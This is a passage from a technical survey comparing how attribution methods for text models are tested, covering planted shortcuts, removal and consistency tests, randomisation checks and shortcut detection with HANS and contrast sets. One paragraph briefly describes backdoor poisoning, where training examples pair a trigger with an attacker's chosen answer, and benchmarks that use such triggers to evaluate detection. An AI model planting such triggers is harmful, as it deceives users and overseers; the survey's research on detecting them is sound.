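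Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For the ordered pair on BERT, precision was 0.71 with the mask token as the baseline but 0.14 with the padding token, which fills up short inputs. With the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered precision to 0.56. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 rarely helped. With a zero baseline, the method did exactly as well on BERT as gradient times input, which needs only one gradient.

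LIME was the most dependable method across the two models, although its precision on BERT fell to 0.59 for the token in context in toxicity comments. Reducing its samples from 3,000 to 100 lowered its precision on BERT from 0.71 to 0.44 for the ordered pair in long reviews. These figures come from a single training run for each model, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

### Leaving the model no alternative

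A model may not use a planted cue, even if the cue predicts the label perfectly. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dog and bird pictures, in which the background always matched the animal. The benchmark's creators had treated the background as the only correct evidence. But a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on these pictures did well with either the background or the animal alone, so an attribution method that highlighted the animal could have been right.

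Their solution is to make the original content useless before planting anything. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that ignores the planted cue can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, this is 50%, so a model that reaches 97% on a thousand test examples must be using the cue.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones. An LSTM with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy but put only 8.6% of its attention on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received an average of 12.0% of the attention over 11 training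 runs, and the uninformative ones received about as much.

The attention weights may still correctly reflect what the attention layer uses, because the LSTM has already combined information from neighbouring words. But a developer looking at them would not discover that the model classifies reviews by the articles they contain.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models that select some words and classify the text from those words alone. In the simple version, these models selected the articles almost perfectly. In the harder version, they sometimes selected uninformative articles and missed informative ones, which would mislead a developer about the rule.

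Researchers can also make the rest of the text uninformative without random labels. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built *GECOBench* from 1,610 sentences in Wikipedia's plot summaries, writing a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". A classifier has to identify the version. Only the changed words distinguish the versions, so a classifier that gets nearly all of them right must be using some of those words.

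Other words may still influence the model. If BERT associates kitchens with women, "kitchen" may push every version of a sentence towards "female" but be outweighed by "he". A faithful method would then give "kitchen" a nonzero score, and the benchmark would count this as an error. Wilming and colleagues expect such effects, since they built the benchmark partly to study the gender bias that BERT acquires before it learns the task.

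Wilming and colleagues measured the share of attribution that fell on the changed words. Integrated gradients, LIME and a Shapley method did best on BERT, but no method matched a baseline that scores words by their correlation with the labels, without using the model. They want attributions to reflect such correlations, so this baseline is a sensible target for them. But a developer who wants to know what the model used should be wary, because the baseline's success shows that a method can score well on this benchmark without being faithful to the model.

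When Wilming and colleagues retrained or adjusted BERT's embeddings, more of the attribution fell on the changed words than when they trained only the final layer. Yet both kinds of classifier identified at least 98.7% of the versions correctly when all gendered words had changed. The score can therefore change because of the model rather than the attribution method, even when accuracy is almost the same.

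### Documents made of shuffled sentences

Poerner and colleagues tested attribution methods on hybrid documents, which require no special tokens or changes to the training set. They trained five networks to classify newsgroup posts by topic and five to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They then shuffled the sentences of the test texts, joined them in groups of ten and had the networks classify the resulting documents. An attribution method is counted as correct if the word it ranks highest comes from a text whose original label matches the network's prediction.

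A network assigned one hybrid, which included the sentence "The Armenians just shot and shot", to the group on Middle East politics. The gradient norm missed because it gave its highest score to "denominational", a word from a different post, while a variant of LIME scored a hit.

The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the five networks for each task.

| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts |
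|---|---|---|
| LIME variant | 91–94% | 83–89% |
| DeepLIFT | 85–94% | 78–89% |
| LRP | 84–92% | 79–89% |
| Integrated gradients | 84–90% | 60–89% |
| Gradient times input | 77–88% | 59–89% |
| Occlusion (one word blanked) | 61–84% | 60–82% |
| Gradient norm | 61–70% | 25–79% |
| Random word | 66–70% | 19–22% |

The random baseline is high on Yelp because there are only two classes, and most of the sentences usually come from the predicted one. The gradient norm did no better than this baseline because it can give the top score to a strongly negative word in a review that the network classifies as positive.

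The LIME variant did best here, as it had on the newsgroup posts with hand-marked words. Occlusion had been good at finding the subjects of verbs but did worse on hybrid reviews, because a review may contain several positive words, and blanking one of them barely changes the prediction.

This ground truth is looser than a verified shortcut because it rests on an assumption about where the evidence is. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that a positive review may contain negative sentences and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. If the network relies on a compliment from a mostly negative review, a faithful method that highlights the compliment gets no hit. The test is also lenient, since any word in a suitable sentence counts as a hit, even "the".

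The newsgroup results show how often the assumption can fail. In 14% to 20% of the hybrids, the network predicted a topic that none of the ten sentences came from. Poerner and colleagues discarded these cases. But the network could make the same mistake in a hybrid that happens to include a sentence from the predicted topic, and that hybrid would stay in the test. Small differences between the leading methods therefore mean little, as with human marks.

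### Networks with hand-set weights

Researchers can set a model's weights by hand instead of training it and checking what it learned. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) built four LSTMs that solve small puzzles perfectly. Two of them decide whether a string contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", allowing other letters in between. In "aacb", both a's and the "b" are evidence, and the "c" is irrelevant.

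These two LSTMs give the same answer for every string but compute it differently. One counts the letters and pairs it has seen, while the other simulates an automaton, a machine that moves from one fixed state to another with each letter. To compare attribution methods on them, Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left. The table gives the average share of the string removed, so lower is better.

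| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Gradient (components added up) | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and did hardly better than chance on the other. Many researchers require attributions to be the same for two models that compute the same function, a property that Sarpong and Commey list as implementation invariance. Hao's networks agree on all strings, but the methods also run them on inputs that are not strings. Occlusion, for example, replaces a letter with zeros, which returns the automaton to its starting state and so erases all earlier letters too.

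Some failures had simple numerical causes. In a third network, which predicts the next closing bracket, the internal functions are so flat that all three gradient methods gave every bracket a score of zero, though LRP did highlight the matching bracket. In the fourth network, which checks whether a string has more a's than b's, the two components of the plain gradient are equal and opposite, so their sum is always zero. The same cancellation spoiled the gradient mean on BERT, and using the norm would have avoided it.

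Hand-built models are also useful for finding software errors. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs synthetic datasets with small networks that each isolate one behaviour, such as two features cancelling out. Running common attribution methods on these pairs revealed a discrepancy in a popular attribution library. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that converts a known program into a transformer's weights.

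### Whether an easy test predicts a hard one

Planted cues are simpler than natural evidence. "#0" determines the label by itself, while the verdict of a film review may depend on dozens of words that each contribute a little. A method that finds "#0" could miss most of those words. When Bastings and colleagues tested gradient times input on an LSTM with long film reviews, it found the single token every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the rule also required a context token.

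Attribution accuracy declines similarly on images. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) trained networks on pictures containing a letter and two boxes, with labels that depended on one object or on several. When one object decided the label, most methods placed, on average, more than half of their attribution on that object. When the label depended on a combination, such as both boxes being present, every method became less accurate, and many highlighted irrelevant objects. Results were worse still when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums. Kim and colleagues therefore regard scores on their simple pictures as a rough upper limit for harder cases.

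People who defend planted cues usually accept this limit. They argue that if a method cannot find a token known to decide the answer, there is little reason to trust it on a review where nobody knows what decided the answer. *AttributionLab* (2023) similarly argues for examining methods on synthetic tests before using them.

This argument is sound only if the artificial case is also easier for the attribution method. Hao's bracket network is easy for a person to understand, but its flat functions make it unusually hard for gradient methods. *Tracr* warns that some methods might rely on features of real models that compiled ones lack. A failure on a hand-built network may therefore not carry over to a trained one. The failures Bastings and colleagues found are harder to dismiss, because their models were ordinary classifiers trained mostly on real text.

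Some planted cues are realistic. For example, an attacker can insert a backdoor into a model by adding training examples that always pair a trigger with the attacker's chosen answer. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses such triggers as ground truth. Detecting backdoors with attribution scores also requires a method that can find these triggers.

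Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real analysis, developers train a model that is certain to use known features and check that their chosen method highlights them. This test model should have the same architecture as the real one, because the gradient norm performed very differently on BERT and the LSTM. It should also include shortcuts with several tokens, since success with one token is weak evidence of success with two.

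For large language models, a dry run means fine-tuning a copy. The *XAI-Units* software supports these models and includes a text test with inserted triggers. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes large models on invented facts, so a model could have learned each fact only from the documents that state it. The paper aims to trace answers to training documents rather than to words in a prompt. But invented facts, such as where an imaginary plant carries out photosynthesis, would also improve tests such as HETA's, because a model cannot answer from memory.

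## Testing attributions against the model's own behaviour

A dry run with planted cues tests an attribution method on a specially trained copy of a model. To test the method on the original model with ordinary text, researchers can compare its scores with human labels, or change the input or the model and check whether the scores fit how the model then behaves. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human labels.

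### When agreement with people is informative

They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Labels made in advance have the same flaw because they record what the model should use, but an attribution method also has to explain wrong predictions, where the model may have used something else.

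Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests of whether explanations help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answers.

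This argument is convincing for most human rationales, but less so for labels that someone has checked against the model. For example, Mohebbi and colleagues confirmed that BERT depended on "pictures" by replacing the word. Agreement with such a label is some evidence of faithfulness.

Checking whether an attribution method highlights a known cue tests its faithfulness only under certain conditions. The sentence must have a single valid cue, since a faithful method could otherwise highlight a different one. An intervention must show that this model's prediction depends on the cue, and no default or competing shortcut should contribute much. The cue must also be hard to find without consulting the model, or a method could match it by favouring nouns or recent words. Planted shortcuts come closest to meeting these conditions. Most grammar tests assume, without checking, that the model uses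 the subject, and most human rationales contain several cues.

### Removing the highlighted words

The most common behavioural test removes the words with the highest scores and measures the effect on the prediction. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the model's original answer given the text $x$, and let $r$ be the selected words. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

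where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the selected words. High comprehensiveness means that the model needed these words. Low sufficiency, despite the name, is the better result, because it means that the words alone nearly preserve the prediction.

Suppose a classifier gives "The plot drags but the acting is brilliant" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One method selects "brilliant" and another selects "acting" (the probabilities are invented):

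| Selected word | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| acting | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The first method is better on both measures. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

These measures need no labels and also work on wrong predictions, but they rest on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently. Like erasure, they can therefore miss words that carry the same information as each other, especially when the model's predicted probability is close to 1. In an example from Delaunay's *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), removing one of two redundant words lowers the log-odds of the answer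 from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

Delaunay studied models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. On natural text, computing Shapley scores from log-odds instead of probabilities did not consistently help. When the models had planted rules and made near-certain predictions, log-odds worked better if either of two words was enough to trigger the answer, but worse if both were necessary. On yes-or-no questions about sentence pairs, no single list of word scores could have described the models well, because a sum of independent scores fitted their behaviour poorly. The median $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.03 for probabilities and 0.33 for log-odds.

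Removal tests are even harder to interpret for generated text. Rezaee and colleagues removed the prompt sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much the output changed. This measure, called comprehensiveness, was limited for every method because the models could write plausible text from memory. Measuring the change by text similarity also favoured methods based on matching words, since these select sentences that share words with the output.

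Removal tests are still standard. *Towards Transparent AI* lists comprehensiveness among the measures of faithfulness, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* relies on two tests that perturb the input. In those tests, its method, CAGE, beat the usual way of adding up scores in all 40 comparisons on two datasets for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by 11% on average. These results consistently favour CAGE, but they all depend on how models respond to altered prompts.

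### Inputs unlike the training data

Removal tests, like erasure, can leave damaged sentences, so a prediction may change because of the damage rather than the missing words. BERT was at least trained to fill in masked words, whereas models that predict the next token were trained on complete text.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace the highlighted words with new ones that fit the sentence. Their test has four steps:

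1. The model under study, called the predictor, classifies a text, and an attribution method ranks its tokens by how much they favour the chosen label over the runner-up.
2. The researchers mask the top 10% of tokens.
3. A second language model, the editor, fills the gaps so that the text fits the runner-up label. It might turn "brilliant" into "wooden".
4. If the predictor does not switch labels, the researchers mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

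The attribution method that needs the least masking counts as the most faithful. The researchers masked 5% to 50% of the tokens in labelled texts and trained three editors to restore them.

To check that the edited texts were natural, they called a text unusual if the predictor assigned it a lower probability than 99% of 200 original sentences. They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. For the general instruction-following version, 20% to 81% of the film review sentences with deleted tokens were unusual, as were over 93% of those with mask or unknown-word tokens. Only 1% to 11% of the sentences changed by the editors were unusual.

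For the version fine-tuned on the classification task, at most 2.3% of texts were flagged as unusual, whichever replacement was used. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to damaged text. But the check uses the model's own probabilities, and fine-tuning may have made the model worse at recognising unnatural text. The low figure therefore does not show that the model's predictions on damaged text are a reliable guide to how it handles normal text.

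The next table gives the mean percentage of tokens masked, averaged here over the three editors. Lower is better, and a text whose prediction never switched counts as 50%. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains full film reviews, and AG-News contains news articles on four topics.

| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Fine-tuned, AG-News | General, SST-2 | General, IMDB | General, AG-News |
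|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Erasure | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Gradient times input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

The gradient norm and erasure clearly beat random selection on film reviews with the fine-tuned model. On the general model every advantage over random selection was small, and on news articles no method consistently beat it. Integrated gradients did no better than chance on the fine-tuned model, but the researchers used only five steps, compared with 100 in Ding and Koehn's evaluation, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method can perform.

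For the general model, the three editors ranked the methods similarly, while deletion and the other simple replacements gave rankings that agreed poorly. This supports using editors, but an editor can change the prediction by inserting an influential word where the original word didn't matter. If "is" is masked in "The acting is brilliant", the editor can write "isn't", and the prediction may flip even though "is" was not the reason for it. The test therefore partly measures where a new word would have the most effect. The researchers also warn that an editor could exploit the predictor's shortcuts.

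Another solution is to change the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of a given set of interventions and the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. For example, if the test masks words, the model must have seen masked text in training. The paper argues that gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure only the effects of tiny changes, and that perturbation methods fail the second. Training on masked text would fix the second problem, but retraining an existing model changes the model that the developer wanted to explain.

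Removal tests can also be unfair because methods remove different amounts of text. One variant keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that methods that assign higher scores keep more of the text. On a five-word sentence, a method with an average score of 0.2 keeps one word on average, and a method with an average score of 0.6 keeps three. The second may look better only because the model sees more words.

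They correct this by raising each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that all keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on the corrected version of comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on sufficiency. The correction makes the amounts comparable, but the inputs are still unnatural because the test replaces the embeddings of dropped tokens with zeros.

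### Scores that should stay the same

Consistency tests avoid damaged text by making a change that should not affect the model's reasoning and checking that the scores stay the same. Ding and Koehn used two such tests and measured the Pearson correlation between the scores before and after each change.

The input consistency test swaps words in template sentences. For example, "The nun bought the son a gift because" becomes "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and the attribution scores should follow the same pattern. The model consistency test compares attribution scores for the same sentence between a "teacher" model and a smaller "student" model trained to imitate it, a process called distillation. The LSTM and QRNN students had one layer fewer than their teachers, while the transformer student had four layers instead of 16.

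The table gives the correlations for items where the model predicted the expected form. Syneval tests whether verbs are singular or plural, and Winobias tests the gender of pronouns.

| Model and method | Input, Syneval | Input, Winobias | Model, Syneval | Model, Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
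| QRNN, plain gradient | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Transformer, plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

SmoothGrad was the most consistent method on the transformer and often the least consistent on the other two networks. For the QRNN on Winobias, switching from the plain gradient to SmoothGrad raised plausibility, the share of sentences in which the cue outscored the attractor, from 24% to 79%, but lowered input consistency from 0.57 to 0.18. In one pair, SmoothGrad correctly ranked "grandmother" above "grandson" and "sister" above "groom", but the scores of the surrounding words changed considerably. The plausibility test ignores those words, so it does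 not measure this instability.

That is a gain in plausibility but not in faithfulness, if input consistency measures faithfulness. The test assumes that the QRNN treats "grandson" and "groom" alike. If "groom" leads it to rely on different words, a faithful method should change its scores. A method could also be perfectly consistent without being faithful. A rule that always gives the second word the highest score would have a correlation of 1 in both tests without using the model.

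Model consistency rests on a more doubtful assumption, that a student model uses the same reasoning as its teacher. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the general form of this assumption, that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning, but leave its validity open. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, but many different computations can produce the same outputs, and a student with a quarter of its teacher's layers may well compute the answers differently. Hao's hand-built networks, for example, gave identical answers, one by counting letters and the other by simulating an automaton.

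Ding and Koehn's results also suggest that the students differed from their teachers in more than size. The input consistency of integrated gradients on Winobias was 0.50 for the original QRNN and 0.89 for its student. The student may have less noisy gradients because it is shallower, even if it computes its predictions in the same way, or it may use simpler rules. If it uses simpler rules, a faithful method should give the two models different attribution scores, and the test would wrongly count this as a failure.

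Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar problem with attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to copy another model's decisions while producing different attention weights. This shows that attention is unfaithful if we assume that models making the same decisions reason in the same way. But attention weights are part of the computation, so the different weights may accurately reflect a different reasoning process.

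Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tried to measure whether models reason similarly instead of assuming it. They trained several models with the same architecture from different random starting points and added untrained ones so that some pairs would clearly differ. For each pair, they measured how similar the two models' activations were on a text and how similar their attribution scores were. With a good method, the scores should be more similar when the activations are more similar. No method was best in every case, although occlusion did best on the LSTM in all three tasks. This design is an improvement, but units in separately trained networks need not play the same roles, so different activations do not always mean different reasoning.

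### Scores that should change

A method that ignores the model easily passes a consistency test, but randomisation tests can detect it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so the attribution scores should change. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The attribution scores for this network should differ from those for a network trained on the true labels.

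The plain gradient changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same picture with random weights as with trained ones, so a developer could not use it to find a fault in what the model had learned. Its pictures look convincing because they trace the edges of objects, but a simple edge detector produces similar pictures without any model.

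Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. However, the rank correlation for signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so their maps retain some of its structure even when the gradient is meaningless. For text, this is another reason to report whether an evaluation uses signed or absolute scores.

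Adebayo and colleagues present these tests as a way to rule methods out. Passing shows only that the scores depend on the weights or the labels. Random scores generated from the model's weights would also pass, because new weights would give new scores. The gradient passed on images, but in Poerner and colleagues' agreement test, the gradient's norm identified a verb's subject less often than a rule that always chose the last word. Failing is more informative, though the scores may legitimately stay a little similar after randomisation, because an untrained network's architecture also affects how it processes an input.

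Consistency tests, too, can disprove faithfulness more easily than they can prove it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a few counterexamples can disprove it, whereas proving it could require checking every possible input. They expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information.

### Where labels and behaviour favour different methods

Several studies applied both kinds of test to the same attribution scores, so the rankings can be compared directly. The table combines results from DeYoung and colleagues, who tested attention, the gradient and LIME by removing words, and from Ding and Koehn, who used the consistency tests.

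| Data and model | Best match with labels | Best on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI), BERT with LSTM | LIME | LIME |
| Claims (FEVER), BERT with LSTM | LIME | LIME |
| Film reviews, BERT with LSTM | Attention | LIME |
| Medical articles, LSTM | Attention | Gradient |
| Pronouns (Winobias), transformer | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |
| Pronouns (Winobias), LSTM | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |

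Attention matched the human rationales best on five of DeYoung and colleagues' seven datasets, but it never had the highest comprehensiveness. The gap was widest on the medical articles, where attention matched the rationales far better than random scores did. Yet removing the words it ranked highest barely changed the prediction (comprehensiveness −0.002), which a reader could not have known from the highlights alone. The classifier was poor at this task (F1 0.43), so it may have attended to the right passage without using it.

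LIME's success on removal may partly reflect its similarity to the test, since LIME scores words by hiding them, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures.

Atanasova and colleagues found more agreement between the two kinds of test. They applied gradient methods, occlusion, a Shapley method and LIME to three architectures and three tasks, masking from 0% to 100% of the words in order of importance. Gradient methods that take the norm over a word's embedding dimensions did well both on this test and on agreement with human rationales. Taking the mean instead gave agreement with human rationales close to, or below, that of untrained models. Bastings and colleagues also found that taking the mean did poorly when they tested with planted shortcuts, so very different tests can give grounds for rejecting the same methods.

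Different models still did best on the two properties. BERT's attributions agreed best with people, while the convolutional network's had the highest masking scores for seven of the nine methods. Both tests also depended on human labels. The agreement test used attributions for the correct label even when the model had predicted another, and the masking test measured the loss of task performance rather than the change in the model's own answer. This shared reliance on correct answers may explain some of the agreement between the two rankings.

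The results of behavioural tests also sometimes conflict. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of DeYoung and colleagues' seven datasets, but KernelSHAP, which also fits a linear model to texts with hidden words, did no better than chance in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editing test on the fine-tuned model. Because the studies used different models, these results do not show which test is wrong. To find out, researchers would need to run removal and editing tests on the same model with a verified cue, and see which test gives its highest scores to the methods that find the cue.

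## Finding correct predictions that rest on wrong reasons

Developers use attribution methods to evaluate models, and in particular to find predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. A model that makes such predictions will fail on inputs where its shortcut or default gives the wrong answer.

### Why accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this example right by understanding the passive, or by assuming that a premise implies any sentence made up of its words. McCoy and colleagues call this assumption the lexical overlap heuristic. They also studied two narrower versions, in which the premise implies any unbroken run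 of its words (the subsequence heuristic) or any complete grammatical unit within it (the constituent heuristic).

All three heuristics usually give the right answer on ordinary data. In the training set of MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. Test sets normally come from the same source as the training data, so a model that uses the heuristic loses little accuracy on them.

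McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs made from templates. In half of them the heuristics give the right answer, and in the other half they give the wrong one. BERT, trained on MNLI, had an accuracy of 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, it did as follows:

| Heuristic | Pair on which it fails | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is wrong |
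|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The difficulty of the sentences does not explain this gap. Crowd workers were right about 75% of the time when the premise implied the hypothesis and 77% of the time when it did not.

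McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra pairs built from the same templates as HANS. The new model got almost every HANS pair right, but its accuracy on MNLI, the standard test set, rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. MNLI accuracy therefore hardly shows whether a model fails whenever word overlap misleads. The retrained model may have partly memorised the templates. On another dataset in which word overlap misleads, its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

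These models are from 2019, and their scores do not show how current models would do. But the problem with test sets applies to any model if the test data contain the same shortcuts as the training data.

HANS shows that BERT tends to rely on word overlap, but it doesn't identify which of BERT's correct answers on MNLI depend on that overlap. To find those, a developer has to examine individual predictions.

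### From a suspicious score to a confirmed shortcut

Attribution scores can help to select the predictions worth examining, and changes to the input can then confirm or dismiss the suspicion:

1. Keep only the correct predictions.
2. Compute attribution scores and flag each prediction whose highest-scoring tokens fall outside the evidence tokens.
3. Change the evidence so that a different answer becomes correct, and run the model again.
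4. Restore the evidence, change the suspect token in a way that leaves the correct answer the same, and run the model again.

Suppose a model correctly predicts "is" after "The picture of the cat", and the attribution method gives "cat" the highest score. Step 3 changes the text to "The pictures of the cat", and step 4 changes it to "The picture of the cats". There are four possible outcomes:

| After changing the evidence | After changing the suspect token | Likely explanation |
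|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes | Prediction stays | The model relied on the evidence, and the flag was a false alarm. |
| Prediction stays | Prediction changes | The model relied on the suspect token and was right for the wrong reasons. |
| Prediction changes | Prediction changes | The model used both tokens, or the ground truth left out a legitimate piece of evidence. |
| Prediction stays | Prediction stays | The model used a default or a third token, or either of the two tokens was enough. |

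If neither change has an effect, changing both tokens can narrow down the explanation. After "The pictures of the cats", a model that defaults to the singular still predicts "is", while a model that needed only one of the nouns to be singular switches to "are".

A prediction can also become much less certain without changing. If the probability of "is" falls from 95% to 55% when "cat" becomes "cats", the model still gives the right answer but depends on the wrong noun. Measuring the change in the logit difference between "is" and "are" is therefore better than checking only whether the answer flips. Replacing words is also safer than deleting them, because deletion can leave the sentence ungrammatical.

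Steps 3 and 4 produce a small contrast set. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines this as a sample of inputs close to an original input $x$, each with its correct answer:

$$C(x) \subseteq \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small limit. A model is consistent on the set if it gets every member right. The full contrast set for the example has four members, and the table shows what models with different rules would predict:

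| Rule the model follows | picture … cat | pictures … cat | picture … cats | pictures … cats | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the subject | is | are | is | are | 4 of 4 |
| Number of the nearest noun | is | is | are | are | 2 of 4 |
| Always singular | is | is | is | is | 2 of 4 |
| Plural if any noun is plural | is | are | are | are | 3 of 4 |

All four models get the original sentence right, but only the first is consistent. The errors of the other three show which rule each one follows. Consistency is also unlikely by luck, because a model that guesses would get all four sentences right only once in 16 tries on average.

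Contrast sets don't require attribution scores, but they only cover changes that someone thought to make. McCoy and colleagues, for example, had to suspect word overlap before they could write sentences to test for it. Attribution scores can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, such as the surname "Kolstad" in the newsgroup posts.

Scores for single tokens are less useful for detecting a shortcut like word overlap, which isn't tied to particular tokens. In the judge and actor example, if the model relies on overlap, "judge", "paid" and "actor" might get high scores, and most readers would accept them as evidence. Low scores for "was" and "by", which show who paid whom, would be the warning sign. Step 2 should therefore also flag predictions in which a necessary evidence token has a low score, even if the highest-scoring token looks reasonable.

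### Two cases of doubtful correct predictions

In Ding and Koehn's sentence about the "recovery", three attribution methods traced a correct singular verb to a singular noun that was not its subject. Ding and Koehn use this example to question the assumption behind much research with probes that a model has used the grammatical cue if it predicts the correct form. The example goes only as far as step 2 of the procedure, so it suggests but doesn't confirm that the model relied on the wrong noun.

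The remaining steps would be harder here than for the picture of the cat. Changing the subject from "fact" to "facts" is easy, but making "recovery" plural means changing "there was a recovery" to "there were recoveries". This alters three words, and "was" and "a" also mark the singular, so if the prediction changed, any of the three words could be responsible. If neither change had an effect, the model might produce singular verbs by default, in which case all three methods were wrong to single out "recovery".

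The second case concerns translation and comes with counts. Sarti and colleagues had models translate sentences that were ambiguous without the preceding text, once with that text and once without it. The table shows how often two of their models chose the right word:

| Model and test set | Correct with context | Correct only with context | Correct either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpusMT Large, SCAT+ pronouns | 83% | 58% | 25% |
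| OpusMT Large, DiscEval-MT pronouns | 68% | 31% | 37% |
| OpusMT Large, DiscEval-MT ambiguous words | 38% | 10% | 28% |
| mBART-50, SCAT+ pronouns | 82% | 55% | 27% |
| mBART-50, DiscEval-MT pronouns | 62% | 32% | 30% |
| mBART-50, DiscEval-MT ambiguous words | 30% | 7% | 23% |

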